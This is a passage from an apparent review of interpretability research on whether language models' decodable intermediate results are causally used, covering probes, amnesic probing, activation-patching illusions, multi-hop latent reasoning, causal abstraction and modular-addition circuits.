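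Researchers still use control tasks, which they can design to test a specific alternative explanation. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written solution would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the solution succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, they trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes' AUROC was 0.28 higher on average than the control probes'. Position therefore can't fully explain the real probes' performance, but no control of this kind can show that the model uses what the probe finds.

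### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT's hidden states to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from the last hidden layer, removed the directions the classifier relied on, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until the classifiers did no better than guessing. They then had BERT predict words from the altered states. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

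| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

With no information removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. A probe could detect where phrases started much better than chance, but removing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt predictions, although six properties is a small sample.

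The large drops in accuracy may partly reflect the loss of other information, because removing detailed parts of speech took away 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions. To check how much of the damage was specific to the property, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to 93% for detailed parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical dependencies, so removing dependencies had destroyed other information too. Removing phrase boundaries from the last layer did no harm, but BERT may still use them in earlier layers.

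### Extracting a digit in another base

Parts of speech are not steps towards an answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with a textbook formula, so that they knew which intermediate results to look for. Each problem gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. The network has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

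y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and mod B means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 543, B = 16 and D = 1, the stages are 16¹ = 16, then 543/16 ≈ 33.94, then 33, and finally 33 mod 16 = 1.

Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from scratch on numbers below 1,000 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base not in the training data. The researchers then fitted linear probes for each stage of the formula and measured their success by R², the share of a quantity's variation that the probe predicts.

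| Quantity | Where probes read it best | R² from hidden states | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Digit-position token, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | Digit-position token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | Digit-position token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The network seems to compute the power, then the quotient, then the answer. A linear formula can read these quantities much more accurately from the hidden states than from the three inputs.

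But the researchers could also decode the intermediate quantities fairly well from the same networks before training, in some cases almost as well as after it. The digit-position token came after N and B in the test prompts, so even random attention weights could carry information about both numbers to it. Random layers compute many arbitrary functions of that information, which a regression can combine to estimate the quantities. For B^D at layer 0, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score, but for the quotients it closed at most about a third on average.

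To find out what the network uses, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to the digit-position token. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking it in layers 2 to 9 left it at 91%. When they also blocked layer 1, accuracy fell to 35%. Attention in layer 1 reads the output of layer 0, whereas the quotients are easiest to decode at layer 2. This casts doubt on the staged account, but probes could already decode the quotients quite well in the earliest layers, so the depth alone doesn't refute it.

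The decisive experiment tested what information travelled along this route. For each problem, the researchers chose three donor problems, each of which differed from the original in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer. They replaced everything the output positions received from the digit-position token, at every layer, with what those positions received from it in the donor run.

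| Donor problem has a different | Network gives the original answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number N | 100% | 0% |
| Base B | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position D | 0% | 99.84% |

The networks' answers never changed when the donor had a different N or B. They should have changed if the output positions used either the rounded quotient or B^D from this route. The rounded quotient in the example is 33. A donor with N = 700 would replace it with 43, and the network should then answer 11, the remainder when 43 is divided by 16. A donor in base 10 would replace the value of B^D, 16, with 10, and the answer should become 6. The route carries which digit the problem asks for, but the quotients at the same token do not affect the answer through it, however easy they are to decode.

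The quotient might still have reached the output some other way. Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task with the rest blocked. With about a fifth of the connections left, counted layer by layer, the networks still solved 93% of problems. In all three networks, information about N, B and D travelled to the output positions mostly by separate routes. The researchers repeated the search with nine threshold combinations for each network and found no stable connection that combined the three inputs earlier.

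They do not conclude that the network never divides N by B^D, because they did not work out what happens at the output positions, where it could still carry out something like the formula. They suggest that the unused quotient may be a by-product, since a transformer applies the same feed-forward weights at every position, and operations that are useful at the output may produce similar quantities elsewhere. The networks were small and were trained on only one task, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in large language models. It does show that a full set of textbook intermediates, decodable in a plausible order, can mislead an observer about how the network produces its answer.

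### Unused, or used somewhere else

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar result for two-layer networks trained on sequences such as "([{}])", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could recover a position's nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, and distances within the nesting less well. Removing the two directions most closely tied to distance had no effect on accuracy, whereas removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 percentage points. In harder versions of the task, blocking attention to the one matching bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point.

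However, the probes read the final layer, where the network has already looked up the matching bracket. Removing a direction there may come too late to matter, as with BERT's phrase boundaries. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the vectors that control the lookup, attention to the correct bracket fell by at least 0.78 from a normal level of about 0.98. These removals took out 8 to 32 dimensions in a 64-dimensional network, so some of the drop may reflect general damage. Still, the researchers conclude that attention probably uses the decodable structure. Their evidence thus shows only that the network no longer needs the information in the final layer, where the probe finds it, which is a weaker claim than "decodable but unused".

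A probe's direction can also affect a model's output when the features most closely aligned with it do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 9B as it judged factual statements after being instructed to answer deceptively. A probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state into features. They ranked these features once by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

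| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

This is because a feature's contribution to the probe's score is its activity multiplied by its alignment, so a perfectly aligned feature that is rarely active contributes almost nothing. The table is therefore evidence against interpreting a probe from its weights alone. It gives little support to the idea that the probe had found something the model ignores, since removing the whole direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers.

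A model can also use information on some runs of a task and fail to use it on others. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that set KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for KEY1. When Qwen2.5-3B answered with one of the other possible words and the prompt had 256 tokens of filler, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct word in 74% of cases, compared with 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens, the probe recovered it in 39%. In a version that gave the same key several values in turn, the rates were 35% with 256 tokens and 12% with 512.

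Karim and colleagues describe the gap with a ratio,

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H),

where V is the correct word, H the hidden state and Y the model's choice among the possible words. A low η means that the state carries much more information about the correct word than the choice reflects. Restating the correct pairing every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score with 1,024 tokens of filler from 0 out of 400 to 399. That is a useful remedy but weak support for the diagnosis, because restating the pairing also puts more information into the hidden state. The probe results are the better evidence. They mean that a correct intermediate result in a hidden state doesn't guarantee that the model reasoned from it on that occasion.

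### When patching misleads

If decoding can suggest a step that isn't there, so can an intervention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that simply copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, and the third produces the output. The states for x = 1 and x = 5 are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch the x = 1 state with the value from the x = 5 state along the direction midway between units one and two. The states differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for x = 5, but the patch produces it only by activating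 the second unit, which no input activates.

Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John gives a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. In one feed-forward layer, patching the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, although patching the entire layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same check on a direction in the residual stream reduced its effect much less, from 141% to 127.5%.

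Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions reflect how networks spread information over many units. They point out that the check can also reject a genuine direction. In the small network, dropping the unreadable part of the third unit's direction leaves only 20% of its effect, so the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. This happens only if the remaining part is left shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again, but rescaling also brings the output back to 5 for the suspicious direction. We therefore can't use the small network to tell whether the check works.

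Wu and colleagues also note that the patch in the feed-forward layer made GPT-2 choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several parts of a model usually share a signal, so one part can be important without flipping the answer. The comparison with the entire layer seems like stronger evidence than either point. If copying everything in the layer doesn't shift the answer as expected, it is hard to believe that a single direction within the layer normally does.

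Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general rule. Let Δ be the difference between two hidden states, split into perpendicular parts Δ₁ and Δ₂, and let g be the gradient of the output score. For small changes,

g·Δ = g·Δ₁ + g·Δ₂

When one part of a patch has a larger effect than the whole, it has merely left out the parts that move the score in the opposite direction. If the whole patch moves the score by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. A direction trained in this way moved the answer of a small Qwen model three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Changing the training objective to match the effect of the whole input, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess. Even the better direction in GPT-2 was somewhat inflated by this standard, since patching the full residual stream had an effect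 of 124%.

Patches can also create states that no input produces, as in the XOR network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search, produced states that departed from natural ones. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a normally inactive pathway and so appear to confirm a false hypothesis. An extra training penalty kept patched states closer to natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter model without making the patches less accurate.

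### What decoding and intervention can establish together

A probe is useful for finding a candidate representation if its accuracy is higher than on a control task and higher than on the same network before training. The intervention then has to test that candidate specifically. The base-digit study did this by changing one input at a time, so that each hypothesis led to a different prediction, including cases where the answer should stay the same. The J-space swaps in the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 come close to this standard, because swapping in the same number at different stages led to different, predictable answers.

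Changing one direction should have no more effect than copying the whole state, but much more than a random change of the same size. Researchers should make the change before the point where the network is thought to use the information. If they trained the direction to produce the desired output, they also need evidence from questions not used in training, and preferably from a different use of the same state.

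An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends removing several directions when removing one has no effect, because the information may be spread across them. In BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images, even removing 16 directions had no specific effect, apparently because the information was entangled with the model's general abilities. Recurrent networks trained on puzzles show a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses. The negative result in the base-digit study is more convincing than most because the same patch, on the same route, changed nearly every answer when the donor differed in D.

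## Whether intermediate results appear in the order the reasoning requires

If a model reasons from "spider" to "eight", it has to compute "spider" first. Gurnee and colleagues found this order when a model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where each result took effect at a later layer than the one it depended on. Factual questions are a harder test, because a model may have seen two facts together so often that it can answer without the intermediate step. The experiments below mostly use such questions and require the model to answer without written working.

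### Two facts and a missing name

A two-step question joins two facts through a bridge entity that it describes but doesn't name. For example, "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" joins (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) to (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) through the bridge entity John Lennon.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested three Llama 2 models on 45,595 questions such as who the mother of the singer of "Thriller" is. To look for the first step, identifying the singer, they changed the song to "Superstition" and used the logit lens to check whether the first token of "Stevie Wonder" became more likely at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". Changes of this kind made the intermediate answer more likely in 71% of cases at the best layer of the smallest model and 78% at the best layer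 of the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

For the second step, they nudged the hidden state x in the direction that raised this recall score R fastest,

x_new = x + α∇R(x),

and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". For very small nudges, it did in 61–65% of cases at the best layer. Both tests succeeded together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

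The results vary widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, the evidence was strong for up to 12 of the 52 kinds, such as questions asking for the national anthem of the country led by a given president. But the tests record only the direction of each change, so even a tiny effect counts as a success. They also don't show which step comes first.

### Reading a hidden state with Patchscopes

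To study the order in which intermediate results appear, researchers needed a readout that works in early layers, where the logit lens often fails, and that can produce names several tokens long. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself as the readout. The researcher runs the model on the question and saves one hidden state. A second prompt gives a few short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder, x. The researcher replaces the hidden state of x with the saved one and lets the model continue. If the model then describes John Lennon, the saved state contained enough information for it to produce that description.

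The researchers applied this method to the last token of "Alexander the Great". The early layers gave "Great Britain", later layers gave "the Great Depression", and only layers after those gave Alexander himself.

The second prompt contains nothing from the original question, so anything specific to that question must come from the saved state. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the insertion can also add information. A state that contains only "John Lennon" and "spouse" might therefore produce a description of Yoko Ono, even if the model had not yet retrieved her name in the original run.

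### First the bridge, then the answer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-step questions and removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing, for example if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then used Patchscopes at the end of the bridge entity's description ("Imagine") and at the last token of the question ("is"). The table gives the average layer at which each name first became decodable in questions the model answered correctly.

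| Model | Bridge, at the end of its description | Bridge, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (40 layers) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B (36 layers) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models tested, the bridge entity appeared at the end of its description several layers before the answer appeared at the last token, which is the order that reasoning requires. The researchers also detected information passing between the two positions in 78–97% of these questions, mostly in the middle layers. But the bridge was decodable at the end of its description in only 46–75% of the questions. At the last token, the answer appeared slightly before the bridge on average in three of the six models.

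The order may also explain why a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. If John Lennon appears too late in the network, the remaining layers may not store the fact about the marriage. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model answered incorrectly, compared with 8.9 when it answered correctly. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by "back-patching". They copied a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, which gave the model more layers to finish the computation. This corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and position.

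That range is an upper limit, because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in questions the models got wrong. A late bridge probably explains some failures, but not all.

*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes a search for the attention heads that carry the bridge entity to the answer. Each head's score is

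BRS = z(I_first) + z(I_both) − z(I_second),

where I measures how important the head is when the question asks only for the bridge, asks for both steps, or names the bridge and asks only for the second step. The function z puts the three measurements on the same scale. A head scores highly if it matters only when the model has to work out the bridge for itself. When a Korean question asked for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, Patchscopes recovered "Australia" from the layer of one such head. The check is generous, since a head passes if the name appears anywhere in the generated text.

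### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, extended the test to chains of up to four facts. They used GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, and kept questions for which the model got both the whole chain and every separate fact right. With Patchscopes, they looked for the first bridge entity at the last token of the subject, the item that starts the chain, and for the final answer at the last token of the question. These are the average layers at which each first became decodable:

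| Steps | Llama 3: first bridge | Llama 3: answer | GPT-J: first bridge | GPT-J: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-step questions in Llama 3, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. At the last token, the whole chain was reversed, with the answer appearing on average at layer 4.24, the third bridge at 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43. GPT-J's averages showed no inversion between the first bridge and the answer, though it had only 42 four-step questions.

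Neither model's averages were inverted on two-step questions, which may be why earlier studies missed the effect. But the order varied between individual questions. Among the Llama 3 questions where both names could be decoded, the answer came first in 37% of those with two steps, 46% of those with three and 70% of those with four.

### Broad recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with a "recall-and-extract" account, in which early feed-forward layers make many associated facts available and attention in deeper layers selects the one that answers the question. Recall happens at every token. For example, if a question ends by asking for a capital city, recall at the last token could make several likely capitals available before the model has identified the country.

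They write the probability of the answer e_n to a question x as a sum over paths π:

P(e_n | x) = Σ_π P(π | x) · P(e_n | π, x)

The model can reach the answer through the bridge entities or directly. Suppose it takes the first path 60% of the time, with 50% accuracy, and the direct path 40% of the time, with 70% accuracy. It will then answer correctly 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7), but a correct answer alone would not show which path produced it.

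To test whether early recall affects the answer, the researchers added noise to the subject in one run, then copied individual states from that run into a clean one. In GPT-J, replacing early states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing states at the subject, especially for longer chains. In Llama 3, replacing those early states had much less effect than replacing states at the subject.

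The account fits poorly with the finding that the early signal mattered most in GPT-J, whose averages were not inverted, and least in Llama 3, whose averages were. Llama 3's early answers may therefore be decodable but contribute little to its output, like the unused quotients in the base-digit network.

### How reliable the first decodable layer is

The inversion also depends on noisy measurements. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes can produce the names of common places from early layers by chance. They followed Biran and colleagues in inserting each saved state at every layer of the second prompt and sampling three continuations each time, which gives each state 96 chances to produce the right name in a 32-layer model. If an uninformative state had a 1% chance of producing it in each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or about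 62%. A common answer could then seem decodable almost from the first layer.

The researchers addressed this by keeping only the tenth of the outputs that were most similar to the question. With one version of this filter, the answer to four-step questions in Llama 3 became decodable at layer 5.76 and the first bridge at layer 5.93. With another, the layers were 5.10 and 5.88. The answer still appeared before the first bridge, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to less than one. A more direct control would be to search for wrong answers of the same kind, such as "Berlin" when the correct answer is "Paris". If the wrong answer became decodable as early as the correct one, the early readings would be weak evidence that the model had already worked out the answer.

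A bridge at one token can be compared with an answer at another, because a layer-4 state at the end of the question cannot depend on a bridge that forms at layer 6, whichever token the bridge forms at. A serious problem with the comparison is that the bridge might have formed earlier at a token between the two, where the researchers didn't look for it.

The results are evidence against a strict rule that each bridge entity must become readable before the answer, but weaker evidence that Llama 3 answers without using the bridge.

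### Routes that skip the middle item

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found clearer signs of a direct route. They gave Llama 3 3B ten examples of a task, such as film titles paired with the director's birth year, then a new title. When the task was to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the logit lens showed the English opposite before the Spanish word. When the task was to give the director's birth year, the logit lens showed no sign of the director, even when the model got the year right. In 82% of examples, there was either a strong trace of the intermediate result or almost none. Patchscopes gave similar results.

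The direct route was more common in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding brought it close to the answer's output vector. The quality of this fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in the strength of the trace. However, the researchers fitted the vector to only the first token of each answer. Many birth years start with the same digits, so the fit may partly reflect how similar the answers were. Their prompts also never mentioned a director, whereas "the performer of *Imagine*" specifies which bridge entity to find.

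*Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes two other experiments that found evidence of shortcuts. In the first, models formed a hidden representation of the bridge entity when they reasoned through it, but not on questions prone to shortcuts. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed the shortcuts. In the second, models doing arithmetic without written working treated operations as if their order didn't matter, and their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

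### Knowing both facts without combining them

A model can also form the bridge entity early enough and still fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-step questions. They left 5% of the facts out of the two-step training questions and taught them only individually. The model learned to answer new two-step questions when the first fact came from this 5%, but not when the second did.

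The researchers traced the failure to the upper layers. When the model recalls a single fact, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers only pass it on to the output. In a two-step question, the lower layers retrieve the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to retrieve the second fact, which they had never been trained to do with the withheld facts. Consistent with this explanation, a linear map from layer 5 to the final layer was almost perfect for single facts but much less accurate for two-step questions.

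Zhang and colleagues then made the model use the same four layers twice, so that both steps could draw on the same stored facts. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the withheld 5%, and to 84% when both did. On questions in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%.

But looping the layers may not be enough when a model is trained to predict every token, as language models are. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models this way and tested them on questions whose bridge entities had never appeared in a two-step training question. Both a standard and a looped transformer answered almost none of these questions. A new design that passed the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding did better at first, but its accuracy later declined as the second step began to fail, even though the model still recalled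 both facts.

The same gap appears in larger experiments. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but rarely answered "What is the birthday of X's friend?" correctly for people who had not appeared in such combinations during training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

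### Dependent steps and parallel look-ups

Some questions are hard to answer by direct association. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Few texts connect technetium with the winner, so a model almost certainly has to find the atomic number, 43, before it can use the year, 1943. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, but was near chance at four steps. GPT-4, a much older model, answered 9.7% and 3.9% of the two-step and three-step questions correctly. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because Greenblatt could not switch off its written reasoning and had to rely on the service to indicate when the model had used it.

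Greenblatt also asked for the sum of two numbers that a model can recall in parallel. Gemini got 89% of these right. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its accuracy fell to 36%. Parallel recall is evidently much easier than a further step that depends on its result.

Steps that occur in order can still overlap. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that, as a looped model follows a long chain of facts, the representation of the next entity grows while the representation of the current one is still present.

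The evidence for ordered computation is strongest for nested arithmetic, translating a word's opposite, and chains whose parts rarely occur together in text. Models often work through two-step questions about familiar facts in order too, but some models answer some questions directly, as Llama 3 3B seems to do with directors' birth years. For longer chains of familiar facts, answers appear early in Llama 3 8B, which suggests parallel recall, but the interventions don't show that the model relies on it.

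## Whether there is one correct description of the steps

The XOR network from the first section can be rewritten so that its steps look quite different, although it computes exactly the same function. This casts doubt on whether there is a fact about what a network's steps are, which we assume when we ask whether "spider" comes before "eight".

### One layer in two sets of coordinates

The network's hidden state is (h1, h2) and its output is h1 − 2·h2. Suppose we describe the state with two other numbers,

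g1 = h1 − 2·h2
g2 = h2

and change the output weights from (1, −2) to (1, 0), so that the output is simply g1.

| Input | (h1, h2) | (g1, g2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

In the old coordinates, the layer counts the inputs that are on and indicates whether both are on, and the output step combines these two values. In the new coordinates, the first number is already the answer, and the output step does not use the second. Both coordinate systems describe the same states, since h1 = g1 + 2·g2.

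Interventions don't settle which description is right. For the input (1, 1), setting h2 to 0 while keeping h1 fixed changes the output to 2, but setting g2 to 0 while keeping g1 fixed leaves the output at 0, even though g2 and h2 are the same number. The results differ because the first intervention holds h1 fixed and the second holds g1 fixed. So the network uses the "both on" indicator in the h description but not in the g description.

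The choice is less arbitrary where a non-linear function acts on each number separately. Here h1 and h2 each come directly from a ReLU. No single ReLU unit could produce g1, because g1 is XOR itself, so the rewritten network needs an extra step to mix the two numbers, which is a reason to prefer the count. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the idea that individual neurons have this special status the privileged bases hypothesis. The idea helps most inside a transformer's feed-forward layers and much less in the residual stream, where most of the evidence for intermediate results comes from, because the stream can be rotated freely, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out.

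### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches (S1) and whether the second pair matches (S2), then answers "yes" if S1 and S2 are equal.

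To test whether a network implements this algorithm, a researcher goes through four steps:

1. Choose an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates, and decide which coordinates stand for S2.
2. Pick two inputs. In the base input, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the source input, the second pair matches.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give S2 the value it has for the source. The algorithm now predicts "yes".
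4. Run the network on both inputs, copy the S2 coordinates of φ(h_source) into φ(h_base), convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and let the later layers finish.

This swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. If it is 100% for every variable across all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under φ. Distributed alignment search, the method at issue in the dispute over patching illusions, trains φ to increase this accuracy.

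Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network in which no grouping of individual neurons matched the two-comparison algorithm, but a rotation of the hidden state did. They also give a more extreme example, in which a hypothetical circuit computes S1 and, separately, computes the final answer from all four objects at once. The circuit never compares the second pair on its own, but S2 can be worked out from S1 and the answer, so a suitable change of variables turns the circuit into the two-comparison algorithm. They accept that many people would deny that the circuit really works this way. They think it does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, but that this may not explain much.

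### Any algorithm, given a flexible enough map

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
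- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. If each state identifies its input, φ can depend on that input in any way, including on what the algorithm would compute from it. If every answer has a state that leads to it, φ⁻¹ can supply a state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only turns the resulting state into an answer. The XOR network breaks the second assumption because (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a hidden state, so no map could find a variable in that state that records which input was on. Sutter and colleagues argue that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy this assumption, if we ignore rounding.

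Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations matched the algorithm much less well by the network's third layer, while maps built from a small neural network matched it almost perfectly at every layer. They then tested the Pythia language models on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. The algorithm for this task records the order of the names and uses it to choose the recipient. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

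The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and training may fail to find it. A third algorithm for the pairs task, which stores the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The problem also arises without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used groups of neurons, with no rotation or trained map. They trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to check exhaustively.

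They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted, and found 85. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fitted the neuron's activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

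As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. Large models may therefore have fewer explanations, since they have to use the same neurons for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

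These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different if one includes a redundant connection that the other lacks, and a part that works alone may not be the part that the whole network relies on. More seriously, two different algorithms both passed the interchange test perfectly in the same network.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have studied one task closely enough to compare complete accounts of the steps. Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They concluded that it represents each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), and adds the angles with identities such as

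cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. The network does this on circles with five values of w and adds up the scores.

The evidence was unusually thorough. Scores of this form accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the real logits with these scores slightly improved the predictions. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others did not hurt performance.

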